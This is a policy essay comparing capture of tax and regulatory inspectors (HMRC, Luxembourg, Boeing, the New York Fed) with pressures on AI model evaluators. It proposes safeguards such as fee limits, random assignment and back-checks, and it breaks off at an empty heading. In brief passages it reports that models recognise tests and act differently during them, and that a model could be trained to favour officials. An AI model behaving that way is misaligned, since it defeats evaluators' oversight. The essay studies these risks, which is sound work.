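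Hartnett admitted that he had wanted to spare the Chancellor embarrassment, which HMRC accepted was an improper consideration. Nicol concluded that the decision would have been the same without it, partly because Dawes had reached the same view for other reasons. Hartnett denied that his own embarrassment had played any part. UK Uncut pointed to his email, but Nicol would not find that he was lying because UK Uncut had not applied to cross-examine him. Nicol called the settlement "not a glorious episode" in HMRC's history, but held that bad administration was not necessarily illegal. Accountancy Age's *Court strikes down HMRC/Goldman Sachs ‘sweetheart’ deal challenge* (2013) reports that UK Uncut's Anna Walker still claimed a victory for having exposed how officials made the decision.

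A discount alone is not evidence of a favour. Another of the companies that Park examined agreed to pay over a billion pounds in a dispute that it had a good chance of winning outright. HMRC was sensible to accept less than the full claim, because it might have received nothing in court. In a private favour, the official gives up public money and gets something for himself, as when tax collectors in Punjab took bribes. Nobody has shown that Hartnett received anything from Goldman. Reopening the deal would have exposed his mistakes, so he had a personal reason to avoid it, but there were also good public reasons to leave the deal alone. The records cannot show how much each reason mattered to him.

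The reforms therefore separated the people who negotiate settlements from those who approve them. In the new system, described in HMRC's *First Tax Assurance Commissioner Report published*, three commissioners decide every case with more than £100 million of tax at stake (previously £250 million) and a sample of cases worth between £10 million and £100 million. One of the three, the Tax Assurance Commissioner, has no dealings with individual taxpayers. Under HMRC's *Tax Disputes Resolution Board remit*, a board of senior staff considers the largest cases before the commissioners do. Its decisions must be unanimous, and members must declare any earlier part in the negotiations as a conflict of interest.

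HMRC reports that in the year to March 2026 its commissioners rejected the taxpayer's position in 33 cases, accepted a revised offer in 15, accepted the original tax return in 9 and sent 5 back for more work. These figures do not show how often the commissioners overruled their own staff, who may have recommended the same outcomes. HMRC also reports that a recent National Audit Office review found staff followed the approval rules closely. The Public Accounts Committee had wanted a demonstrably independent assessor with a statutory basis, but HMRC gave the job to one of its own commissioners. The commissioner who now holds it is also HMRC's chief finance officer.

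### Tax rulings in Luxembourg

A company can also reach an understanding with a tax authority before any dispute begins. The company describes a planned arrangement, and the authority confirms in writing how it will tax the profits. Such a ruling helps an honest company that wants to know its tax bill before it invests. But if the arrangement moves profits out of another country, that country loses tax without being represented in the discussions.

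In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published hundreds of confidential tax rulings that the accounting firm PwC had obtained in Luxembourg for more than 300 companies. Some of the arrangements reduced the tax on very large profits to almost nothing. The documents were genuine, and they contained no evidence that companies had bribed officials. Luxembourg's government insisted that the rulings were legal. The country benefited from granting generous terms, because even a low rate of tax on profits from elsewhere brought in money and jobs.

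The European Commission tried to prove that some tax rulings were unlawful subsidies. It ordered Luxembourg to recover tax from Fiat in 2015, from Amazon in 2017 and from the energy company Engie in 2018. The companies and Luxembourg contested these decisions, and the EU's courts eventually annulled all three, mainly because the Commission had not judged the rulings by the correct reading of Luxembourg's own tax law. The Commission won a similar case about Ireland's rulings for Apple, and in 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that Apple owed Ireland €13 billion. Even experts with the full documents can therefore disagree about whether a secret ruling is an illegal favour or an ordinary application of generous law.

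In 2015, EU governments adopted the main reform, a directive that has required tax authorities to send one another summaries of their cross-border rulings since January 2017. The governments with the most reason to object now receive this information, but the public does not, and the Commission receives only part of it. In a 2021 report on the exchange of tax information, the European Court of Auditors found that national authorities made too little use of what they received.

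Two PwC employees, Antoine Deltour and Raphaël Halet, leaked documents to the press, and a Luxembourg court convicted both in 2016. Luxembourg's highest court overturned Deltour's conviction for the leak in 2018. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Halet's conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve designs on its behalf. In 2009 Boeing began choosing these employees itself and managing them through a special unit. They were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions.

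Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false readings from a single sensor. The House of Representatives' transport committee investigated how the aircraft was approved and published its final report in September 2020.

The committee obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of its delegated employees, conducted while they were working on the MAX. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. This is unusually good evidence of informal pressure because Boeing collected it before the crashes, so the answers were not influenced by disputes over who was to blame for them. The survey does not show that pressure led anyone to approve a particular part of the MAX. The committee also found that delegated employees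 knew about safety concerns that did not reach the FAA. In some disputes, FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, for example over how well the MAX's rudder cables would survive an engine breaking apart.

A panel of experts appointed by the transport secretary, however, reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but that was concealment from the regulator rather than pressure on an inspector. A jury acquitted one pilot in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

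The evidence of pressure was more direct at Boeing's factory in South Carolina. In 2020 the FAA alleged that managers there had put undue pressure on Boeing employees who inspected aircraft on the agency's behalf, and it proposed fines of about $1.25 million. Boeing settled the following year.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects to do certification work on the agency's behalf, and must assign FAA staff to advise them. These delegated employees may speak to the FAA directly, and supervisors at makers of large aircraft face civil penalties for interfering with their work. The law also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety violations.

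These protections did not change who pays the inspectors. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and made interference harder. But the panel thought managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. This kind of pressure is difficult to prove under a rule against interference, because a manager can give an inspector a poor raise without mentioning an aircraft.

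### Examiners inside the banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York pays its own examiners, so the banks they supervise have no say over their salaries. But some examiners work mostly with one bank and depend on its staff for information. Anthropic cited resident examiners of this kind as a model for its embedded evaluators.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed staff and delivered a confidential report in 2009. He found that employees deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that the search for consensus diluted their conclusions. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up and encouraging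 them to disagree.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 and began examining Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and urged her to change the finding. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, seven months after she started.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in September 2014. Some of the most useful recordings concern a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander, which the senior examiner at Goldman privately called "legal but shady". At a meeting, an examiner asked Goldman whether it had obtained a regulatory approval that the deal seemed to require. Afterwards, a colleague worried that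 such questions might discourage Goldman from telling the Fed about its deals. METR and Redwood Research had a similar worry when they edited their report on OpenAI's agents.

The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra solely because of her performance. Goldman said it did have policies on conflicts of interest. A federal judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal the next year. The law she sued under protected people who reported violations of laws or regulations, and the guidance she accused Goldman of ignoring was neither a law nor a regulation. The courts therefore never decided whether her finding was right or why she lost her job.

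The recordings are strong evidence of how examiners talked, but much weaker evidence of why Segarra was fired. The public heard only excerpts, and an employer can have both good and bad reasons for firing someone. The Beim report makes the excerpts more convincing, because other employees had described the same culture two years before she arrived. It also suggests that hiring outspoken people achieves little if their managers still decide which findings to keep.

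In November 2014 the Federal Reserve Board began a review of whether dissenting views reached the officials who make decisions about the largest banks. The Board had already taken over more of those decisions from the regional reserve banks, including New York. Officials in Washington may be less deferential to the banks because they are further away, but they still rely on the examiners for their facts. The change also did not address examiners leaving to work for banks. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner who had moved to Goldman obtained confidential supervisory documents from a friend still at the Fed, much as Sweet did at KPMG.

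### What recurs, and what leaves no record

Money seldom changed hands in these cases. The people supposed to check a company wanted something else it could affect, such as a job, a quiet working relationship or a way to avoid admitting a mistake. Most could also give a respectable reason for being lenient. Hartnett could say HMRC should keep its word, and the Fed examiners could say they needed Goldman to keep talking to them. Both reasons were true, so an official's explanation rarely shows whether there was also a worse reason.

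Leniency was also easier where one person or a small group controlled the decision. Hartnett could approve his own deal. At Boeing and the New York Fed, inspectors had formal authority but worked under managers who could overrule them or end their careers. An inspector's objection had little effect unless it reached someone outside the chain of command, as the HMRC lawyer's did.

People who see only fragments of a confidential arrangement can judge it too harshly or too leniently. In the Goldman settlement, secrecy hid the concessions that Goldman had made in return, so the deal looked worse to outsiders than it did to Park. At KPMG, secrecy hid a real deception.

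The largest weakness of this evidence is that it includes only cases that became public. Insiders who broke confidentiality revealed the HMRC and Luxembourg cases. A partner's suspicion exposed the KPMG scheme, Segarra carried a recorder, and Congress investigated Boeing's inspectors after 346 people had died. An arrangement that did no visible harm and upset no insider would probably have left no public record. Famous cases can show how informal deals work, but not how common they are. They probably overrepresent deals that were clumsy, large or disastrous.

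A routine check of many cases gives a better idea of how often an authority departs from its procedures. In July 2011, before the parliamentary hearings, the National Audit Office reported on how HMRC had handled 27 large disputes. HMRC had departed from its normal approval process in six of them, using special arrangements in four of the largest and overlooking a step in two others. The later review of the most worrying cases found faulty procedure but no unreasonable settlement.

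## Where the comparison with tax and regulatory corruption holds and where it fails

The reforms in Gujarat and Punjab worked under conditions that AI evaluation may not share. A law required the inspections, a second person could often repeat the measurement, and there were hundreds of factories or thousands of taxpayers. The table compares an AI evaluator's position with these conditions and with those that had made inspectors lenient.

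| Feature | Tax and regulatory inspection | AI evaluation | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of information | The company or taxpayer has most of the facts | The developer has nearly all of them | Yes |
| Expecting to return | Common | Almost universal | Yes |
| Public checking | Files are confidential | Unreleased models and contracts are confidential | Yes before release, less so afterwards |
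| Discretion | Wide in settlements, narrow in measurements | Wide in most conclusions about risk | Yes, for settlements |
| Legal powers | Inspectors can usually demand records | Most evaluators need an invitation | No |
| A correct answer | Often exists | Often disputed | Only in part |
| Benefit at stake | Cash, jobs or a quiet life | Mainly access and influence | Yes, except for cash bribes |
| Secrecy | Mostly protects the company | Also protects the public | Only in part |
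| Aims of the two sides | Usually opposed | Often shared | Weakly |
| Numbers | Hundreds or thousands | A handful of developers, few evaluators | No |
| The state's interest | Models assume it wants the truth | It may be customer, promoter or adversary | The assumption is doubtful in both fields |

### Where an evaluator resembles an inspector

An AI developer knows how its models behaved in training and what its staff use them for, just as a factory owner knows what the factory emits. AI evaluators may be even worse informed than tax inspectors, who can often compare a tax return with records from banks and employers. Brundage and colleagues report that overloaded providers sometimes substitute a weaker version of a model without notice, and that outsiders have little ability to detect the change.

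Evaluators also expect to work with the same developers again, and they have more to lose than most inspectors. A New York garage that failed a car risked losing one customer out of hundreds, while an evaluator that offends a leading developer may lose access to one of the few companies whose models it most needs to study.

The comparison with tax and regulatory corruption holds better for models that a developer uses only internally than for models on sale. HMRC's settlement with Goldman stayed secret until a lawyer disclosed it, but once a model is on sale, millions of users may discover what the evaluator left out. An evaluator therefore risks more by being lenient about such a model than about an internal one.

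Discretion varies in the same way across these cases. A Gujarat auditor reported a dust reading that somebody else could check by measuring, whereas HMRC's officials had to judge what a set of disputes was worth. A retired judge who read all the papers could say only that their settlement was reasonable. An evaluator's conclusion that a risk is "low" is much more like that settlement than a dust reading.

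### Guests without powers

The comparison fails on bargaining power, because most AI evaluators cannot even insist on seeing a model, while officials in Punjab could seal the property of an owner who did not pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. In his view, what an evaluator accepts depends on how much dignity it has.

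Some kinds of corruption are less likely when an evaluator cannot delay a release or impose a fine. A corrupt tax inspector sells a decision not to use a power, such as the power to demand payment. An evaluator without such powers has less to sell, so it would find it hard to extort money, and a developer has less reason to bribe it. But the developer can still decline to invite the evaluator back. Bribery is therefore a poor model for AI evaluation, and informal pressure is a better one.

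Financial auditors have a partial substitute for legal powers. If a company refuses them information, under professional standards they should reflect this in their opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions from unjustified refusals. A developer will fear this only if the auditor is free to publish the conclusion and readers know that an audit took place.

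### Leniency without a correct answer

If a tax collector records half of what an owner owes, a colleague can recalculate the bill. Some tax questions are harder, as the long litigation over Luxembourg's rulings showed, but the law at least provides a standard to argue about. Brundage and colleagues write that there are no universally accepted criteria for auditing the most advanced AI systems. Organisations differ on what counts as a dangerous ability, and evaluators often don't state their standard for passing a model.

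Two evaluators could find, for example, that Calder's model helps with computer attacks in 3% of attempts. One of them, Harrow, might call the risk acceptable because Calder closes suspicious accounts, while the other might call it unacceptable because an attacker can open another account. A back-check would catch an invented number but could not settle that dispute.

Test results may themselves be misleading. Evaluators told NPR that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently during them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results held outside the test setting. Two honest evaluators could therefore agree and both be wrong. Inspectors measuring emissions from factory chimneys don't face this problem, but those testing Volkswagen's diesel cars did, because the cars' software reduced emissions when it detected an official test.

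The lack of an agreed answer also makes it harder to clear an honest evaluator of suspicion. HMRC could point to Park's review when critics called its settlements sweetheart deals. An evaluator accused of being lenient with a developer can show that it followed its method, but its critics may dispute the method too.

### Access, secrecy and shared aims

Bribes in Punjab and Mexico City had a going rate, and investigators could in principle look for the money. The benefits in AI evaluation are closer to those in the KPMG and HMRC cases, where officials wanted a job or a quiet working relationship. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR wrote that access to non-public models and free use of developers' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with AI companies.

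Unlike a bribe or a job offer, access is something an evaluator needs in order to do its work. An evaluator can also believe that keeping its access serves the public, and it may be right. If Harrow drops one harsh sentence and gets to examine Calder's next three models, the public might learn more. But Harrow could use the same reasoning to drop the next harsh sentence too.

Secrecy also has more public value in AI evaluation than in most tax cases. A company's tax file is confidential mainly to protect the company, while some AI findings would help attackers. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues add in *Public vs Private Bodies* that published results could end up in the training data of later models. According to Brundage and colleagues, even the questions and answer keys of a biological weapons test may be too dangerous to publish.

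Publishing everything is therefore a poor remedy for lenient AI evaluations. A better model is Park's review of HMRC, in which an outsider read the confidential papers and reported a conclusion. A similar review of AI evaluations would require an outsider chosen by neither the developer nor the evaluator.

Tax inspectors and taxpayers officially want opposite things, whereas many evaluators share the stated aims of the developers' safety staff, and some used to be their colleagues. METR disclosed that it worked in a research centre that also hosted staff from AI companies, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit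 foundation. METR said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

These ties suggest a motive that the tax models leave out, though they do not show that anyone softened a report. An evaluator may tone down a criticism without hoping for anything in return, because they think that a cautious developer deserves support or that an embarrassed one will stop reporting its mistakes. The New York Fed's examiners, who worried that awkward questions would make Goldman less open, are a much closer parallel than Punjab's tax collectors.

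### Too few developers and evaluators

Accountants limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, so that the firm can afford to lose that client. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), part of the international ethics code for accountants, sets a threshold of 15% for clients of public importance, such as listed companies. If a client's share exceeds the threshold for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before publication. After five years, the firm must normally resign. In the UK, ICAEW's *fee dependency limits*, guidance from a professional body, sets a stricter limit of 10% for listed and other public-interest clients, and 15% for the rest.

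An AI evaluator whose only income was equal fees from six developers would get 16.7% from each and exceed both limits. It would need ten equal clients to meet the 10% limit, and few evaluators could find that many developers of the most advanced models. The evaluator could also take on other work. If *n* developers pay equal fees and the limit is *L*, at least 1 − *nL* of its income must come from elsewhere.

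| Developers paying equal fees | Share from each, with no other income | Other income needed for a 15% limit | Other income needed for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 55% | 70% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | None | None |

Unequal fees make the limits harder to meet, because the largest client then pays more than the average. Losing a client also makes an evaluator more dependent on the others. If seven clients pay equal fees, each supplies 14.3% of the total, which is within the 15% limit. If one leaves, each of the other six supplies 16.7%, and the evaluator is over the limit with all of them. FRC's *Key changes to the revised Ethical Standard* reports that small British audit firms described this danger as a "downward spiral" when the UK's audit regulator consulted on a related rule.

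The accounting rules have exceptions that AI evaluators would probably need. IESBA lets a firm stay after five years if there is a compelling public interest, such as a lack of viable alternatives. A regulator or professional body must agree, and an outside accountant must review each audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold than 10% or 15%. That seems realistic, but a higher threshold would permit the dependence the limit is meant to prevent.

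Fee limits would also miss some of the most important conflicts. METR would meet any fee limit because it takes no fees, yet it depends on developers for access. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees could hardly affect its income, but NPR found that it also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. The two companies' press releases about the embedded evaluators did not mention that relationship.

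Random assignment has a similar problem. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, estimated that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Most specialise, so only a few may be able to examine a particular risk. If a lottery picks one of four evaluators for each new model, a given evaluator has a 68% chance (1 − (3/4)⁴) of getting at least one of a developer's next four models. With 34 evaluators, the number of audit firms in the second year of the Gujarat trial, the chance would be 11%.

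A lottery among four evaluators would still be useful, because a harsh report would not reduce an evaluator's chance of being drawn again. But a developer could try to win favor with all four by offering jobs or free credits, which would be much harder with 34. And if only one evaluator can do the biological tests, a lottery cannot be used for them.

Leniency is also harder to detect in AI evaluation because there are so few evaluations. Bennett and colleagues could find a tiny change in pass rates because they had data on millions of car tests. Suppose that an honest AI evaluator would find a serious fault in 30% of models and a lenient one in only 10%. After ten evaluations, the lenient evaluator would have a 74% chance of having found a serious fault in at most one model, but the honest evaluator would still have a 15% chance of the same record. Such a record would justify a closer look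 at the evaluator but wouldn't be enough to accuse it of leniency.

### When the government has its own interest

The standard tax model assumes that the government wants the truth because it will receive the money, but governments don't always behave this way, even in taxation. Luxembourg gained from generous rulings, and Hartnett wanted to spare the Chancellor embarrassment. In AI, a government may buy a developer's models, promote the national industry or be in open conflict with the developer. It might prefer a reassuring report if it is promoting the industry, or a damning one if it is in conflict with the developer.

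A customer may not want the behaviour that a safety evaluator rewards. An evaluator may credit a model for refusing to help with violence, while a defence ministry may consider the same refusal a fault. The Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute of this sort. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Amodei refused to give way because he was concerned that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones.

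Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld it 2–1 in September. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks. In the summer, a California judge had ruled that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the two cases concerned different laws, and that the law in the appeals case does not require the government to show hostile intent.

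A government evaluator testing Claude during this dispute would have known which findings could help the Pentagon. That is a motive for pressure, but there is no evidence that anyone altered a finding about Claude, and the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had a security reason for its position.

The US executive branch both evaluates and buys AI models, and it has great power over developers through export licences for chips, antitrust cases and contracts. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four developers. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, fear that a developer could train a model to favour particular officials, perhaps without being asked, and that an evaluator working for those officials would have no incentive to look for this. They give no example of this happening.

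The Trump administration also distrusted private evaluators, a small community that officials suspected of being both too harsh on AI developers and too friendly with them. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials distrusted the evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, the president's former chief adviser on AI, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". According to Curi, some White House officials also thought evaluators were too close to the leading AI companies.

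Trump endorsed outside auditors in the accord of September 2026, but the earlier hostility may still matter. An evaluator that wants officials to find it acceptable has a reason to avoid sounding either alarmist or friendly to the industry. It is therefore hard to predict which way the pressure would push a report, and nobody has shown that it changed one.

The evidence of interference is stronger for the government's evaluator, CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cites people familiar with the matter who said officials had told the unit to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order. In April 2026 the White House had asked the unit's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his appointment. Some officials thought the request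 stemmed from the feud with Anthropic.

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of CAISSI's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official said coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. By November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

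These accounts rely heavily on anonymous sources, but they describe actions as well as a motive. The halt to publication limited what the public could learn, and an informal reporting line gives the White House a way to influence findings without leaving much of a record. None of the accounts identifies a finding that the White House changed. Security was also a plausible reason to withhold some results, but a weaker reason to withhold all of them.

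### The case for public evaluators

Stein and colleagues still consider public bodies the most independent evaluators. They compared nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation, finance and nuclear security, and found that public bodies tended to do more of the work where the risks were severe, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. They want public bodies to take part directly in the most sensitive tests of AI models, including those that examine their internal workings, and to supervise private firms that do more routine work. Unlike a private auditor chosen by the company, a public body doesn't need to win the next contract, and it answers to the public.

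The comparison describes how governments divide the work and does not measure which auditors were more accurate. Its independence ratings are explicitly idealised. Aviation is one of its examples of strong public involvement, yet Boeing's own employees did much of the regulator's checking on the 737 MAX.

But recent events in Washington partly support their case. In August, Congress asked why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes how the campaign group Protect Democracy requested the government's secret rules for evaluating advanced models, sued, and received 132 pages, which Marcus called "very partly" revealing. Still, a freedom-of-information request cannot obtain a private evaluator's contract with OpenAI.

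Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire enough experts and partly to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. Dillingham and colleagues would keep a public evaluator but place it under Congress, separating it from the officials who buy AI models and negotiate with their developers. Congress also has political interests, but its members belong to rival parties, so a suppressed finding would be more likely to leak.

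Public accountability also does not protect a public evaluator's staff from their superiors. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* noted in 2025 that nearly everyone at CAISI's predecessor was a probationary employee, and so easy to dismiss. A memo had suggested that agencies consider firing such employees, but the institute's staff kept their jobs.

Money is a further limit. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the US may need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, but CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each employee cost $200,000, the whole budget would pay for 50 people, with nothing left for computing. A public evaluator that small has to rely on developers for much of its evidence, so it has its own reasons to stay on good terms with them.

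## Rules that limit informal pressure, and what current AI rules contain

A developer can pressure an evaluator when choosing it, negotiating its contract, reading its draft or deciding whom to invite next. A rule that limits pressure at one stage often shifts it to another. For example, a developer that cannot edit reports has more reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

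A regulator or an independent body could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign one to each model, at random or by expertise. Evaluators would then gain nothing from a reputation for leniency. This safeguard has the best evidence. In a trial in Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly at plants that had not chosen them, although the trial also changed their pay and added back-checks. Developers could no longer pick the evaluator that knows their models best, and somebody would have to fund the list. A developer could evade the rule by lobbying over who is on the list, narrowing what the evaluator may test or, where no law requires an evaluation, refusing one.

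An easier option is to let the company choose its evaluator, but give the decision to someone other than the managers whose product is being tested. In companies listed on US stock exchanges, a committee of independent directors hires the financial auditor. This makes the auditor somewhat less dependent on the managers, but the directors answer to shareholders, who may also want a quick release.

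Assigning evaluators does less good if the developer can still reward them afterwards. Studies of bond ratings and factory audits found more lenient verdicts where the inspected company paid. Paying evaluators from a central fund would end direct payment by the developer, though it would require a levy and an administrator. The developer could still offer them free computing credits, research grants or consulting work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep their audits strictly separate from consulting. At the third of their four audit levels, they would not let the audited company pay at all.

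### Access after a harsh report

Suppose Calder's contract gave Harrow access to every major model Calder trained over three years. Calder could end the contract only for a listed reason, such as a leak, and only if an independent arbitrator agreed. Harrow could then write a harsh report on one model without losing access to the next. In theory this removes much of the reason to soften a report, but nobody has tested such a contract in AI. METR has kept its access to Anthropic after publishing critical reviews, which shows only that one developer tolerated a prominent critic.

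The main drawback for Calder is that it might have to put up with a slow or careless evaluator for three years. The two sides would also have longer to become friends, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotating evaluators for this reason. A fixed term without renewal would deal with both problems fairly well, because Harrow could not lose its access early or earn an extension by being lenient.

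Calder could comply with this contract and still make the access nearly useless, for example by supplying a weaker version of the model or answering questions a week late. The contract needs to specify the number of days, the versions and the limits on requests. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that the parties may struggle to foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over access to an independent mediator who can decide quickly. Without a mediator, the developer can delay resolving a dispute until the model is on sale.

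### Publishing, redacting and keeping a record

A right to publish protects readers best if it lets the evaluator publish its conclusions and disclose that the developer removed something. SecureBio, which helped write the AEF-1 standard, has published its own version of this rule. Developers may read a draft and point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to redact results to hide poor performance. SecureBio tells readers whether any redactions affect its conclusions. Where publication is appropriate, it also issues its own report beside the developer's, so that the developer cannot present SecureBio's findings out of context.

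An evaluator still has to get a developer to accept such a policy. SecureBio works inside Anthropic and needs permission to publish that work. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with these principles, although they concern tests of models and SecureBio's project reviews a risk report.

The evidence for publication rights is modest. In METR's engagements, these rights have helped readers see which claims they must take on trust, but nobody has shown that they make an evaluator's conclusions stricter. They also increase the risk of leaks and may make the developer less candid. A developer can evade the rule by defining "confidential" very broadly or by delaying a report until the model is obsolete. A time limit would prevent the delay, but a broad definition is harder to deal with because somebody independent of both sides would have to read the withheld passages.

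A written log would make pressure on a draft easier to detect. The evaluator would record every contact about its findings, every change the developer requested, the reason given and how the evaluator responded. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar system, in which companies would comment only at set points in the audit and the final record would include their objections and the auditor's answers where appropriate. The evidence that a log would help is indirect and comes from cases such as KPMG, where investigators used emails to reconstruct what had happened. Keeping a log requires little beyond staff time, but people can avoid it by making a phone call. A log is also of little use if one side can edit it later, so a neutral third party could hold copies of the evaluator's notes and drafts.

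An analyst can soften a sentence before anyone else reads it, and no log can record that change. Brundage and colleagues suggest pre-registration, a practice from medical trials in which researchers write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. If Harrow decides in advance that "repeatedly" means more than 5% of conversations, its analyst has much less room to choose a milder word. Pre-registration helps less with unexpected findings, which may be the most important ones, because nobody can define them beforehand.

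### Outside interests and second inspections

Disclosing an evaluator's interests takes little effort and would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath. But a hospital that learns an evaluator receives free computing credits still cannot tell how much less to trust the evaluator's report.

A cooling-off period goes further by making people wait before they move between a developer and an organisation that audits it. The evidence for it is mixed. In one study, credit analysts inflated their ratings of future employers, but in another, they became more accurate when their chance of a bank job rose. A cooling-off period is also a heavy burden in a field where many of the best-qualified people have worked for a developer and own its shares. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

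Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the person leading an audit could hold no direct stake in the company, while everyone else involved would disclose any stake they have. Someone who had recently left the company could still do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor. They admit that the leader might be a front for a subcontractor who does the real work, and suggest that leaders personally sign their findings, a practice that has improved financial audits. None of these rules prevents a developer from telling a tester that it will hire them when the cooling-off period ends.

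Back-checks catch some leniency whatever its cause, because they test the findings and not the evaluator's motives. Suppose evaluators carry out 24 evaluations a year and a public body has a second team repeat a random fifth of them. An evaluator responsible for four of the 24 would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of facing at least one check. If each repeat cost as much as the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, the repeats would cost about $1.5 million to $3 million a year, a small sum for this industry. A developer could undermine the checks by altering or deleting the version the first team tested, so it would have to preserve each tested version for a set period.

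Somebody also has to act on what the checks find. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, subject to final government approval. It would also accredit and inspect auditors, and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. Several governments would appoint and remove its board members, to protect it from capture by any one government. People from outside both AI and auditing would hold a significant share of the board seats.

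The PCAOB's history shows how such a body could fail. Its staff leaked inspection plans to KPMG, and the government later removed most of its board. Creating an equivalent for AI would also require legislation, which could take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors and insurers to pay for public studies of audit quality, including studies of whether two auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

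Partnership on AI proposes a lighter approach that needs no new law, in which auditors would form professional associations that vet applicants, investigate complaints and expel members for misconduct. Members might also agree to let the association see client information when it checks their work. But an expelled auditor could still work for any developer willing to hire it.

### Whistleblowers and uninvited researchers

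If every other safeguard fails, the public may depend on an insider, as it did in the HMRC and Luxembourg cases. These cases are good evidence that insiders can expose secret arrangements, but they do not show how many more would come forward with better legal protection. Protection has drawbacks, because some complaints will be wrong and some will reveal legitimate secrets. Letting people complain confidentially to a regulator reduces the second problem. Employers can evade the law by giving another reason for a dismissal, and a narrowly written law may not cover the complaint, as Carmen Segarra discovered at the New York Fed.

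Brundage and colleagues also mention bounties for employees who reveal that a company has hidden something important from its auditors. A bounty might uncover information that only employees have, but, like any reward for finding faults, it could tempt them to exaggerate.

Researchers who test public models without an invitation avoid most informal pressure, because developers have no invitation to withdraw. But developers can still close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a developer's terms, not to punish people who test in good faith. The version that Brundage and colleagues recommend would require researchers to follow published rules of testing, report dangerous flaws responsibly and not misuse sensitive data. Because criminals might pose as researchers, anyone claiming protection would have to show that they met these conditions.

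Auditors may also need some protection from lawsuits. A small auditor could be sued if its report caused a developer's share price to fall, and might therefore decline to examine the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues are cautious about such protection because a badly written rule could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

### What the current texts require

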